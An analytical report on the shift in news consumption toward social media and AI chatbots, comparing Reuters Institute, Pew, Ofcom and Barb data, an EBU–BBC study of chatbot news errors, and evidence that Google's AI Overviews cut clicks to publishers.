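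Pew Research Center's randomly recruited American panel is a useful check on the Institute's results. In August 2025 Pew asked 5,153 adults how often they got news from chatbots, and 2% said often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never, according to *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news. The results are not exactly comparable, because Pew asked about frequency and the Institute about the last week, but Pew also found few regular users and almost nobody who relied mainly on chatbots.

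### Growth since the fieldwork

YouGov finished the main fieldwork for the Digital News Report in February 2026. The nine-country survey, about six months later, also used YouGov's panels, with about 2,000 people in each country. The Institute has surveyed six of the nine countries on AI every year since 2024: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States.

| Average of the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
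|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use it to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Use it for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| News users as a share of weekly AI users | 17% | 18% | 18% |

The last row, calculated from the others, suggests that use of AI for news has tripled almost entirely because more people use AI. AI users are no more likely to use it for news than they were in 2024. If that proportion stays the same, only 18% of people in a country would use AI for news even if everyone there used AI every week. But the proportion may rise, because the share of AI users who use it to get information has grown from about six in ten to three-quarters, and some of these people may later start asking about the news.

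The 9% in the six countries and the 10% in the Digital News Report are close but cover different sets of countries. The Digital News Report, the larger survey, includes many markets in Asia, Africa and Latin America where use is higher, while five of the six countries are rich democracies.

The six-country rise from 6% to 9% is also hard to reconcile with the Digital News Report, which found no growth in the United States, Britain and France. If use had stayed flat in these three until September, the average for Argentina, Denmark and Japan would have had to rise by 6 points in a year. It seems more likely that use began to grow in some of the first three after February.

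There is some evidence of this for the United States. *Опрос* (2026), an account of Pew's November findings by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, reports that about one in seven Americans now get news from chatbots and that the share has risen over the last year. That figure probably combines people who answered "often" or "sometimes", in which case use rose from 9% in 2025 to about 14%. If it also included those who answered "rarely", the share would have fallen, since the 2025 total including them was 25%.

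*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that before the November 2026 midterms, 8% of American adults had asked chatbots about the elections, most of them about candidates or issues.

### What people ask chatbots to do

The Institute asked people in 45 markets who use chatbots for news what they do with them. The most common answer was asking follow-up questions.

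| Use | Share of people who use chatbots for news |
|---|---|
| Ask a follow-up question about a story | 42% |
| Get the latest news | 35% |
| Summarise news | 34% |
| Judge how reliable a news source is | 33% |
| Make news easier to understand | 30% |

If these proportions hold for all 48 markets, only 3 or 4 in 100 respondents use a chatbot to get the latest news. People who ask a follow-up question already know something about a story, and many must have learned it elsewhere. Losing readers who want background affects a publisher differently from losing readers who want to know what happened, because explaining a story often takes more reporting and gives people more reason to subscribe.

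Asking follow-up questions is the most common use of chatbots for news in 33 of the 45 markets. In South Korea and Taiwan, where many people are used to services that collect news from several publishers, the most common use is getting the news. Summaries come first in Britain and Canada, and easier explanations in Austria. Asking a chatbot to judge a source ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may have good reason to want a second opinion on what they read, though a chatbot's judgement of an outlet depends partly on what other sources have written about it.

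Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, and 39% said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news. Other reasons included summarising complicated stories (36%), bringing together reports from different outlets (35%) and translating news into their own language (33%). Only 24% said chatbots were the first place they went for most things, so people seem to use them for news more for particular tasks than out of habit.

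Publishers could meet some of these needs themselves. The Reuters Institute suggests clearer writing, summaries for people with little time, and explainers that anticipate readers' questions. It doubts that publishers can match a chatbot's ability to give a personal answer to any question, and advises against copying what AI companies already offer. It also thinks publishers would have difficulty helping readers judge sources, since readers have reason to be sceptical when a newspaper assesses its own reliability or that of its competitors. A chatbot may seem more neutral, at least to people who don't think about which sources it uses or which company made it.

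### Trust among users and non-users

Overall, 20% of respondents trust news from AI chatbots, including 44% of users and 17% of non-users. If a tenth of respondents are users, the overall figure would be 0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 = 19.7%, which rounds to the published 20%.

By the same calculation, users who trust chatbots make up 4.4% of all respondents, while non-users who trust them make up 15.3%. More than three-quarters of the people who trust chatbots for news therefore didn't use one for news that week. Trust may still encourage use, since about 22% of those who trust chatbots use them for news, compared with 7% of everyone else.

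The Institute also found that markets with more trust in chatbots tend to have more people using them for news. A straight-line relationship between trust and use accounts for 81% of the variation in use between markets for chatbots (R² = 0.81), compared with 49% for social media (R² = 0.49).

The Reuters Institute's plausible explanation for the difference is that getting news from a chatbot is still mostly a deliberate choice, so people who distrust the answers have little reason to ask. People on Facebook see news while looking for something else, and can keep using the site without trusting the news there.

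Even an R² of 0.81 does not show whether trust leads to use. People may try chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them after getting useful answers. Enthusiasm for new technology could also raise both trust and use, as could a tendency in some countries to agree with any survey statement. That tendency would probably strengthen the link for social media too, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two figures.

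R² also measures how closely the markets follow a line, regardless of how steep the line is. Suppose that 44% of users and 17% of non-users trusted chatbots in every country. Trust would then be 18% in a country with Britain's level of use and 21% in one with South Korea's. R² would be 1 because the markets would lie exactly on a line, even though a large difference in use would correspond to only a small difference in trust.

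Following the same people before and after they start to use chatbots would give better evidence. Experience might not always increase trust. Simon and colleagues gave respondents true-or-false questions about AI and found that those who knew more were more aware of AI tools. But among people with similar awareness, those who knew more used and trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they understood its limitations.

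In the same survey, 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers, compared with 44% in the Digital News Report. The difference is probably mostly due to what the Institute asked about, since people can trust the answers they got last week, on subjects they chose, while doubting news from chatbots in general. The two surveys also covered different countries, and people had more time to get used to newer systems before the later one.

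People use AI more for convenience than because they trust its answers. In the survey, 64% said they used it because it was faster and easier, and 56% liked asking questions in ordinary language, but only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Many people seem willing to have a chatbot explain journalists' work but unwilling to have AI produce the news. While 67% were comfortable with news made by people, only 19% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under human supervision, and 12% with news made entirely by AI.

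### How journalists tested the answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, tested how chatbots handle news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. They used a common set of questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, and judged whether each answer was accurate, represented its sources properly, separated fact from opinion and gave enough context.

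The Association for International Broadcasting's summary, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, reports that the study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major errors of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information. DW, which took part, described an answer that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

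Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. If the journalists reviewed equal numbers of answers from each of the four assistants, the other three averaged about 35% ((4 × 45 − 76) ÷ 3). The overall figure of 45% is therefore a poor estimate for any one assistant, and ChatGPT users should expect a lower rate than Gemini users had in 2025.

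Some coverage made the errors sound worse than they were. The News International's headline, *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, could suggest that nearly half the answers were false. Only 20% had a major accuracy problem, so more than half of the faulty answers failed for another reason. An answer could report the news correctly and still fail because it credited the BBC with someone else's report.

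Sourcing errors can do harm, particularly when an assistant attributes a claim to a trusted broadcaster that never made it. The EBU and BBC published a guide to the kinds of mistake the journalists found, including invented links, wrong credit for news agency reports, an over-confident tone and answers that change too easily with the wording of a question. A user who knows nothing about the subject would struggle to notice most of these.

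### What the error rates can show

The test demanded more about sources than most people's questions do. Journalists told the assistants to use reports from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, then judged how well the answers did so. This fairly tests whether an assistant represents the BBC correctly, but someone who asks Gemini about an election without naming an outlet gives it fewer chances to misattribute a claim. Error rates in everyday use may therefore be higher or lower than in the test.

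Public broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI companies for people's attention and the EBU wants regulators to hold those companies to account. Their journalists know their own reporting well enough to spot a subtle distortion, but they may judge a rival's summary more strictly than a reader would. The result would be more convincing if the panel included independent reviewers who did not know which system had written each answer.

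The test also didn't compare chatbots with people. If the same journalists had marked 3,000 short explanations by other journalists, they would have found some significant problems in those too. The 45% figure shows that AI companies had a serious problem to fix, but without a matching figure for journalists, it can't show how much less reliable a chatbot is than a newspaper.

The journalists collected the answers in the early summer of 2025, using the free versions of the assistants, and the companies have since released much more capable models. In the BBC's own reviews, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. The EBU and BBC warn against comparing that study directly with the full international results, because many more broadcasters took part in the later one. The 2025 rates are a poor guide to how often today's systems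 make mistakes, though the kinds of mistake are still worth testing for.

The companies' known responses were general. In its coverage of the study, Reuters quoted earlier statements in which Google welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft said they were working to reduce invented answers. Perplexity claimed 93.9% accuracy for its research mode. That score came from short factual questions with a single correct answer, so it doesn't contradict the broadcasters' findings. An assistant can name the right chancellor but attribute the wrong policy to him, or cite an article that doesn't support its answer.

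### Whether users notice the errors

About half of Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew Research Center in 2025 that they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, and only 24% found it easy to tell what was true. According to the Digital News Report, people who follow links from chatbots to the original story are more likely to be checking the news or its source than people who follow links from search or social media.

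Chatbot errors matter more when users are less able to notice them. Someone who has read a newspaper report can often tell when ChatGPT's explanation of a paragraph doesn't fit, but someone who asks whether an unfamiliar website is reliable has much less to compare the answer with. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask for this kind of judgement. The EBU and BBC did not test this task directly, but sourcing was the assistants' most common weakness in their study.

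One response is to limit which sources a chatbot can use. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, is launching a chatbot that draws only on sites the company considers reliable, according to Pew Research Center. The chatbot will link prominently to its sources, and NewsGuard will share revenue with their publishers. Limiting the sources should reduce the risk that an answer repeats a fabricated story, but a chatbot can still misread a reliable article or attribute it to the wrong newspaper. Users would also have to trust NewsGuard's ratings.

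## Other surveys and audience meters on the same shift

Two large national surveys, one in the United States and one in Britain, still find that more people get news from television than from social media. Both reach some people who would never fill in an online form, so they are a useful check on the Digital News Report's ranking of news sources. They also use different questions, which matters at least as much as how they find their respondents.

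### The United States

Pew Research Center recruits its panel by picking home addresses at random. In late August 2026 it asked 5,166 panel members whether they got news from each source often, sometimes, rarely or never. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports the results. "At least sometimes" means they answered "often" or "sometimes".

| Source of news | At least sometimes, 2020 | At least sometimes, 2025 | At least sometimes, 2026 | Often, 2026 | Preferred source, 2026 |
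|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 65% | 63% | 70% | 25% | 12% |
| News websites or apps | 68% | 65% | 66% | 27% | 21% |
| Television | 68% | 64% | 63% | 31% | 28% |
| Social media | 53% | 53% | 59% | 26% | 19% |
| AI chatbots | not asked | 9% | 15% | 3% | 1% |

Social media trail television by 4 percentage points and trail news sites by 7. Television's lead shrank by 4 points between 2020 and 2025, then by another 7 in the last year. Facebook's decision to show more news may have contributed, but that wouldn't explain why search rose by 7 points over the same year.

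Pew's results differ most from the Digital News Report's on news sites. The share of Americans who use them at least sometimes has fallen by only 2 points since 2020, while the Reuters Institute's average for publishers' own sites and apps has fallen by 12. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since someone who used to read a news site every morning and now looks at it once a fortnight can still truthfully answer "sometimes". The effect is visible in television news, where the share who watch at least sometimes fell by 5 points in six years, but the share who watch often fell by 9, from 40% to 31%.

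The two surveys can also give different results for the same country. In the 2025 Digital News Report, 54% of Americans used social media and video networks for news in the last week, 50% used television and 48% used news sites and apps. Pew's figures for that year were 53%, 64% and 65%. The results almost match on social media but are 14 to 17 points apart on the other two. The more likely reason is that Pew's looser question adds many people who visit a news site or watch a bulletin only now and then, but few social media users, because people who see news there open the apps every day. YouGov's online panel probably also includes too few people who rely on television, but that would not explain the gap for news sites.

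Pew also asks people to choose the one source they prefer, so each person counts once and the comparison between publishers and platforms is fairer. Television, radio, print and news sites add up to 58%, against 32% for social media, search and chatbots. In 2020 the totals were 73% and 23%. Most Americans still prefer to get news directly from publishers, but publishers' lead has fallen from 50 points to 26. The yearly figures are erratic: 27% preferred television in 2023, 34% in 2025 and 28% in 2026.

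Smart TVs do not seem to have distorted the American figures much. More Americans now use streaming services than subscribe to cable or satellite, but Pew Research Center found in 2025 that most people who get news from television still rely on cable, satellite or broadcast channels.

### Britain

Between November 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom's contractor surveyed 5,397 people aged 16 and over, 3,718 online and 1,679 face to face, according to Ofcom's *Annex Methodologies* (2026). It asked them where they had seen or heard news in the last month, and told them to include news that they "just happen to see or hear".

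Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026) puts broadcast television at 76% and social media at 60%, while its *News Report 2026* (2026) puts publishers' websites and apps at 57%. Social media in Britain have therefore passed publishers' sites by about the same margin as in the Reuters Institute's global average, but they are still 16 points behind television.

Ofcom's broader category of online intermediaries includes social media, video-sharing services, search engines, AI tools and news aggregators such as Apple News. Together these reach 73% of adults, still just below television.

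Totals for online news can make platforms look further ahead than they are, because they include people who open a newspaper's own app. In Ofcom's survey, 82% get news online by any route, and in Pew's, 88% get it at least sometimes on a phone, computer or tablet. Quinn, in *Ofcom*, reported that online news first passed television in Ofcom's 2024 edition, by 71% to 70%. Social media stood at 52% that year, well behind television.

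#### What the wording does

Ofcom used to ask where people got news "nowadays". It now asks about the past month, defines news more broadly and reminds people to count news they came across by chance. The share who get news online was 70% in Ofcom's 2025 edition and 82% in the new one, and the share for television, including on-demand, rose from 68% to 79%. Ofcom says the new approach raised reported news use on every platform and advises caution in comparing years. Few people can have started watching television news between the two editions, so most of the 11-point rise must come from the changes to the survey. That rise is much larger than the 2-point lead on which the Digital News Report's headline depends.

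Two careful surveys can also produce very different figures for Britain. The Reuters Institute found that 40% of Britons used social media for news in the last week, while Ofcom found that 60% did in the last month. The Reuters Institute's online panel should give the higher figure. Its much lower one suggests that Ofcom's longer period and its reminder about chance encounters affect the results more than the difference in sampling does.

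The contrast is greater for AI. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of Britons used chatbots for news each week. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that 21% of people in Ofcom's survey had used AI for news in the past month, and 13% had used ChatGPT to get information about current events. Asking about "current events" probably includes people who would not describe asking ChatGPT a question as getting news.

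#### Few people rely on platforms alone

Ofcom found that 2% of British adults get news only from social media, and 5% only from online intermediaries. The Reuters Institute's global figure for social media and video networks alone is 12%. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because Ofcom's covers a month and the Reuters Institute's a week, and people have more time in a month to come across a second source. Still, Ofcom's figure suggests that platforms have not replaced publishers in Britain.

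Much of the news on platforms in Britain also comes from publishers. The BBC is the provider people most often report seeing on the main social and video services. Counting those encounters raises the reach of BBC News from 77% to 80% of adults, and from 66% to 73% of those aged 16 to 24. The overall gain is small because most people who see the BBC on Facebook or YouTube also use it directly.

Children rely less on publishers. Among 12- to 15-year-olds, 78% get news through social media, 39% watch it on television and 16% go to news organisations' own sites and apps. On TikTok, slightly more of these children see news from influencers, independent commentators and other online creators (46%) than from British broadcasters (42%). Broadcasters are ahead on the other large networks, including YouTube.

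### Young people across the European Union

RIA Novosti reported in November 2026 that 42% of Europeans aged 16 to 30 named social media as one of their main sources of political and social news, and 39% named television. The agency did not identify the survey, but the figures match the European Parliament's Youth Survey, a Eurobarometer poll published in February 2025.

A 3-point lead is small for this age group. In the Digital News Report, platforms led the next main source by 32 points among 18- to 24-year-olds. The European respondents were up to 30 years old and could name several main sources, so television could be a second choice. The question was also about politics and society, and young people may still turn to a broadcaster for those subjects even if they get celebrity or sports news from Instagram.

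### What television meters record

Barb measures British television viewing without relying on people's memory. It has equipment in about 7,000 homes with some 16,000 people, who identify themselves when they watch. This lets Barb count how many people in each home watched a programme, and it weights the results to match the population.

Barb combines this panel with data from devices across the country, which record when anyone plays something on a broadcaster's streaming service, such as BBC iPlayer. The device data cover far more viewing than a panel can but don't show who is watching, so Barb needs both. Barb also measures some viewing of YouTube and other services on television sets, and on phones, tablets and computers that use the home's wi-fi.

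In 2025, people in Britain watched an average of 4 hours and 27 minutes of video a day at home. Ofcom reports that 53% of this, or about 142 minutes, was broadcasters' content watched live, recorded or on demand. Video-sharing platforms accounted for 51 minutes, including 41 on YouTube.

Broadcasters are losing viewers more slowly than traditional television is. The share of people who watch live or recorded television in an average week fell from 71% in 2022 to 54% in 2025. Broadcasters' total weekly reach fell only from 78% to 70%, because more people used their streaming services, such as the BBC's iPlayer.

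People watched 19 minutes of YouTube a day on a TV set in 2025, up from 9 in 2022, and nearly half of home YouTube viewing now takes place on a TV. Survey respondents may call this television, but audience meters count it as YouTube, even when a broadcaster made the programme.

These figures cover all video, including football and drama, so they show that broadcasters still have most of Britain's video viewing at home, but not that they have most of its news viewing. Barb also doesn't count viewing outside the home, such as TikTok watched on a train, so it probably understates the use of platforms, whereas an online survey panel probably overstates it.

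Reach depends on the minimum viewing time used to measure it. Barb counts someone as reached after three consecutive minutes of viewing, while Ofcom normally requires 15. A person whose only television that week was a ten-minute bulletin would therefore count under Barb's definition but not Ofcom's. The Digital News Report sets no minimum.

### Reach and time

People can spend more total time with a source that has fewer users. If 50 people use one source for 5 minutes a day each and 40 people use another for 20 minutes each, the daily totals are 250 and 800 minutes.

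Ofcom estimates that adults in Britain spend an average of 72 minutes a day on news, according to Ponsford. They spend 26 of those minutes with online intermediaries, by far the largest share, and 8 on publishers' websites. Television reaches slightly more people than intermediaries do (76% to 73%) but accounts for less news time.

Intermediaries reach about 1.3 times as many people as publishers' sites but get more than three times as many minutes. Dividing the minutes by the share of adults who use each gives about 36 minutes a day per user for intermediaries (26 ÷ 0.73) and 14 for publishers' sites (8 ÷ 0.57).

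These times are survey estimates, and people are poor judges of how long they spend scrolling. The 26 minutes also include search, aggregators and AI, so social media's share is smaller. The remaining 38 minutes presumably go mostly to television, radio and print. If so, publishers' own outlets together still get well over half of Britain's news time, though no single outlet gets as much as intermediaries do.

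### Where the results agree and conflict

| Source | Country | Method | Measure | What leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Average of 48 markets | Online volunteer panels | Used for news in the last week | Social media and video networks (54%), ahead of television (52%) |
| Atske | United States | Randomly recruited panel | Get news there at least sometimes | Search (70%); television (63%) is ahead of social media (59%) |
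| Ofcom | Britain | Online and face-to-face interviews | Saw or heard news there in the last month | Television (76%), ahead of social media (60%) |
| Ponsford | Britain | Ofcom survey estimates | Minutes of news a day | Online intermediaries (26 minutes) |
| РИА Новости | European Union, ages 16 to 30 | Opinion survey | One of the main sources of political and social news | Social media (42%), ahead of television (39%) |
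| Ofcom | Britain | Barb's meters | Time spent on all video at home | Broadcasters (53%) |

The surveys agree most closely on age. Despite different samples and questions, all three place the change from social media to television somewhere between 35 and 50. In the United States, social media lead television by 75% to 46% among people aged 18 to 29 and by 69% to 53% among those aged 30 to 49. In Britain, they lead among people under 35 and are level with broadcast television at 35 to 44. In the Digital News Report, television is the main source for people aged 45 and over. If people keep their habits as they get older, television will lose its lead in both countries.

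The other surveys and audience meters also broadly agree on the direction of the shift, though the British evidence is weaker because Ofcom changed its questions. Pew found social media rising and television slowly falling. Barb's meters, which don't depend on question wording, recorded a fall in traditional viewing. The decline of publishers' own sites is less certain, since Pew found hardly any.

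The surveys conflict on the date and size of the crossover. Social media lead television by 2 points in the Reuters Institute's average, but trail it by 4 in Pew's survey and by 16 in Ofcom's. Some of this is real variation between countries. The average includes many markets where people use social media for news far more than the British do, so neither national survey can disprove it. But social media led television in one of the two American surveys in 2025 and trailed it in the other, which suggests that the date of the crossover depends partly on who conducts the survey and how.

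Better measurement of phones would help more than another survey. Ofcom says it will explore passive monitoring, which records what people do on their devices instead of asking them. If it could also distinguish news clips from football clips, it would provide a figure for news viewing that neither Barb's meters nor people's memories can supply.

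## Traffic records and company accounts of news publishers

Traffic records show that publishers' visits from Google search fell by about a third in a year, although many people say they often click through from platforms to publishers' own sites.

### What people say about clicking

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute they always or often click through to the original source. The figure was 44% for people who get news from search engines and 36% for those who get it on social media. The Institute also published much lower figures for all respondents in the 27 markets where it asked the question, including people who never use the service for news.

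| Service | Always or often click through, among its news users | Always or often click through, among all respondents | Share of respondents who use it for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 42% | 4% | 9% |
| Search engines | 44% | 19% | about 43% |
| Social media | 36% | 17% | about 47% |

The columns are consistent: 42% of the 9% who use chatbots for news is 3.8%, or about 4% of all respondents. The figures marked "about" come from the reverse calculation (19 ÷ 0.44 and 17 ÷ 0.36). In South Korea, 14% of people use chatbots for news and 56% of those users click through regularly. That is 7.8% of all respondents, which matches the 8% the Institute reports after rounding.

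A publisher can use the 4% figure to estimate how many people might reach it from chatbots. The 42% figure is the share of chatbot users who click through after getting an answer. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, confused the two when it wrote that only 4% of chatbot users click through.

Publishers could still lose traffic if readers moved from search to chatbots, even though the figures for the two are similar. People who use chatbots for news are more likely to be news lovers (38%, compared with 22% of all respondents), who might click more on any service. "Often" is also vague. Someone who asks ChatGPT two questions a week and opens one source could give the same answer as someone who searches 20 times a day and opens ten. Some people may also overstate how often they check sources.

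The most common reason for clicking on all three services is to get more detail. Among those who click, 51% of chatbot users, 59% of search users and 60% of social media users give this reason. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of chatbot users who click do so to verify facts and 43% to find out about the source. It calls chatbot users "far more likely" than others to click for these reasons, but the Reuters Institute puts the differences between services at 9 percentage points or less.

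### What the traffic records show

Chartbeat's software records page views on its clients' websites and where the visitors came from. In its data, Google search visits to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. In the United States they fell by 38%, but the comparison starts in the month of the 2024 presidential election, when Americans had an unusual amount of news to search for.

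The election can't explain the worldwide fall. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search still fell by 34% in a year in Chartbeat figures that start a month later, in December 2024.

Small publishers seem to have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% at sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and by 22% at larger ones. Axios suggests that well-known brands and direct relationships with readers protect the larger publishers. Part of the difference could also come from how Chartbeat grouped the sites. If it used their size at the end of the period, a site that fell from 12,000 daily page views to 8,000 would count as small because it had lost traffic.

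Chatbots have replaced very little of this. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in the year to December 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page-view referrals. News sites get more page views from AI platforms than other kinds of site do, but the lowest engagement per article, perhaps because many visitors check one fact and leave.

In the survey, people who regularly click through from search outnumber those who do so from chatbots by only about five to one, but the ratio of actual visits is much larger. In July 2025, search engines and Google Discover supplied 19% of referrals to 565 American and British news sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. Even people who often click through from chatbots must therefore make few visits, or fewer than they think.

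#### Total visits and shares of visits

Total page views at Chartbeat's clients fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal for a year with fewer elections. Axios credits larger publishers with finding other ways to attract readers, and reports growth in direct visits and in referrals from email and apps. Search also supplies a limited part of the traffic, so a drop in search visits has a smaller effect on the total. If search brings a site 20 of every 100 page views, losing a third of those 20 lowers the total by about 7%, even if the site finds no new readers.

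Percentages of traffic can make the loss look smaller or larger than it is. The July 2025 figure of 19% was higher than the 15.5% recorded in January 2019, and Search Engine Roundtable presented it as a sign of stability more than a year after Google introduced AI Overviews. But the figure combined search with Discover, so growth in one could hide a fall in the other.

PPC Land reports that search fell from 51% to 27% of publishers' referrals between 2023 and 2025, and wrongly concludes that they lost half their Google search traffic. The share would fall by the same amount if search referrals stayed at 51 while referrals from other sources rose from 49 to 138. Chartbeat's page view counts are better evidence because they do not depend on traffic from other sources.

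#### Newer figures and forecasts

Some later reports repeat old data. In July 2026, Axios' *The digital world disruption* described a "total collapse" of Google search traffic and said that Axios itself had lost visits. Its evidence was the same 34% fall in publishers' search traffic over the year to December 2025.

A British forecast published that month also rests on older figures. The AOP, a trade body for online publishers, commissioned a study of eight large publishing groups with 10.8 billion page views over six months. Google search referrals fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). If they kept falling at that rate every quarter, referrals in the third quarter of 2027 would be 48% of their level in the first quarter of 2025 (0.929¹⁰). The arithmetic is right, but one change between winter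 and spring is a weak basis for a forecast of more than two years. Comparing the same quarter in successive years would at least remove seasonal differences.

Publishers expect search traffic to fall by a further 43% over three years, according to a Reuters Institute survey of 280 media leaders published in January 2026. Having just lost a third of their search visits, they may be too pessimistic, or they may underestimate future losses. A 43% fall over three years is about 17% a year, so the average forecast was for the decline to slow. If that forecast proved right, search visits would end up at about 38% of their November 2024 level (0.67 × 0.57).

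### AI answers on Google

Google's ordinary results pages include summaries called AI Overviews. Google also offers AI Mode, which replaces the list of results with a conversation in which people can ask Gemini further questions.

When YouGov carried out the survey, Google mostly withheld AI Overviews from searches about breaking news. Soon afterwards, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used a program to enter 55,393 trending American searches into Google from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Overviews were less common for politically sensitive subjects.

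A search for the name of a politician who has just resigned is therefore less likely to bring up a summary than a question about how her party will choose a successor. This gives publishers some protection for breaking news but much less for explainers.

Overviews can also show searchers sites they would otherwise have missed. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. But a citation is of little use to a publisher if few people follow the link.

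After the survey, in May 2026, Google presented a plan to make AI Mode central to search, according to Reeves. It has also tested overviews that open in full without a click. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a blog post from a search marketing company, reports that Jay Peters of The Verge noticed the test. It was inconsistent, and most of his searches later showed the shorter form again. Even if neither change brings AI summaries to breaking news, both could leave less room for links on other searches.

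### An experiment that hid the summaries

Chartbeat's figures can show that visits fell after Google added AI summaries, but they can't show that the summaries caused the drop. Records of individual searches have a similar weakness. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. But Google chooses which searches get an overview, and these may include searches that would lead to few clicks anyway, such as how many days there are in a leap year.

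In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by deciding at random who would see the summaries. Their 1,065 American participants installed a Chrome extension on their computers that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. One group used Google as usual. For another, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

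| Searches | Clicks per search, overviews shown | Clicks per search, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google would show an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google would not show an overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks to other websites by 38% ((0.61 − 0.38) ÷ 0.61). Users made no such clicks in 72% of searches with overviews and 54% of searches without them. For searches that would not have had an overview anyway, the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. This is good evidence that the overviews caused the loss of clicks, since the groups differed only where the extension changed the page.

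The hidden-overview group also helps interpret studies that only observe people. With overviews removed, searches that would have triggered one produced nearly as many clicks as other searches (0.61 and 0.66). So in this sample, the overviews caused most of the difference in clicks between pages with and without them, and the kind of search caused little of it.

More than 80% of overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and these accounted for almost the whole effect. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. Google did not place overviews at random, so some of this contrast may come from differences in the kinds of search rather than from the overview's position.

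In a later account with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8%. They found that links inside overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. They found no difference between visitors who had seen an overview and those who had not in how long they stayed or how often they left at once, although Google has argued that people who click after seeing an overview are more valuable visitors. People who no longer saw overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

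#### How much of the fall this explains

Overviews reduced websites' clicks from Google by about 16% across all searches in the experiment. They would have appeared on about 42% of searches, where they reduced clicks by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. The other searches averaged 0.63 clicks. The overall average was therefore about 0.525 clicks per search with overviews (0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63), and would have been about 0.622 without them (0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63).

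This 16% is about half the fall that Chartbeat recorded in a year, and some of it must have happened before that year began, because Google introduced overviews in 2024. Either overviews affect news sites or phone users more than the average website in this desktop experiment, or something else also reduced search visits. Some people may have started to ask ChatGPT instead of Google, and people probably search for news less as their interest in it falls. The experiment did not separate news searches from others, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

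A study of Wikipedia supports an effect of similar size. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English articles with versions in other languages, whose readers did not yet see AI summaries. Traffic to the English articles fell by about 15%, according to Xu and colleagues. However, summaries can easily replace an encyclopedia's answers to factual questions, and English speakers may have changed their habits for other reasons in the same months.

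Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Many of them left the experiment or installed another extension to escape AI Mode. The remaining participants clicked on far fewer websites than people who used ordinary search, but they probably liked AI Mode more than most people do. The result gives publishers reason to worry about Google's plans, but it is a poor estimate of how much traffic they would lose.

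Some of the losses blamed on AI also started earlier. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that search traffic to Business Insider fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. The first two years of that period came before AI Overviews. The article also reports that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Many would have done so without the overviews, since around half of searches in the experiment led to no website even when the extension hid them.

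### Google Discover and Reach

Google also sends publishers visitors who haven't searched for anything, through Discover, the personalised feed on many phones. Discover can bring a huge number of readers to one article and hardly any to the next. The Reuters Institute found that use of Discover was growing overall, although some publishers were losing visits from it. Chartbeat recorded a 21% fall in Discover traffic in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford, and a 15% fall in the year to December.

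Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher and the owner of the *Mirror*, the *Express* and around 100 other titles, lost much more. Its traffic from Discover fell by 46% in the second half of 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Plunging Google Discover traffic hits Reach digital revenue*. Its page views rose by 6% in the first half of the year but fell by 8% in the second.

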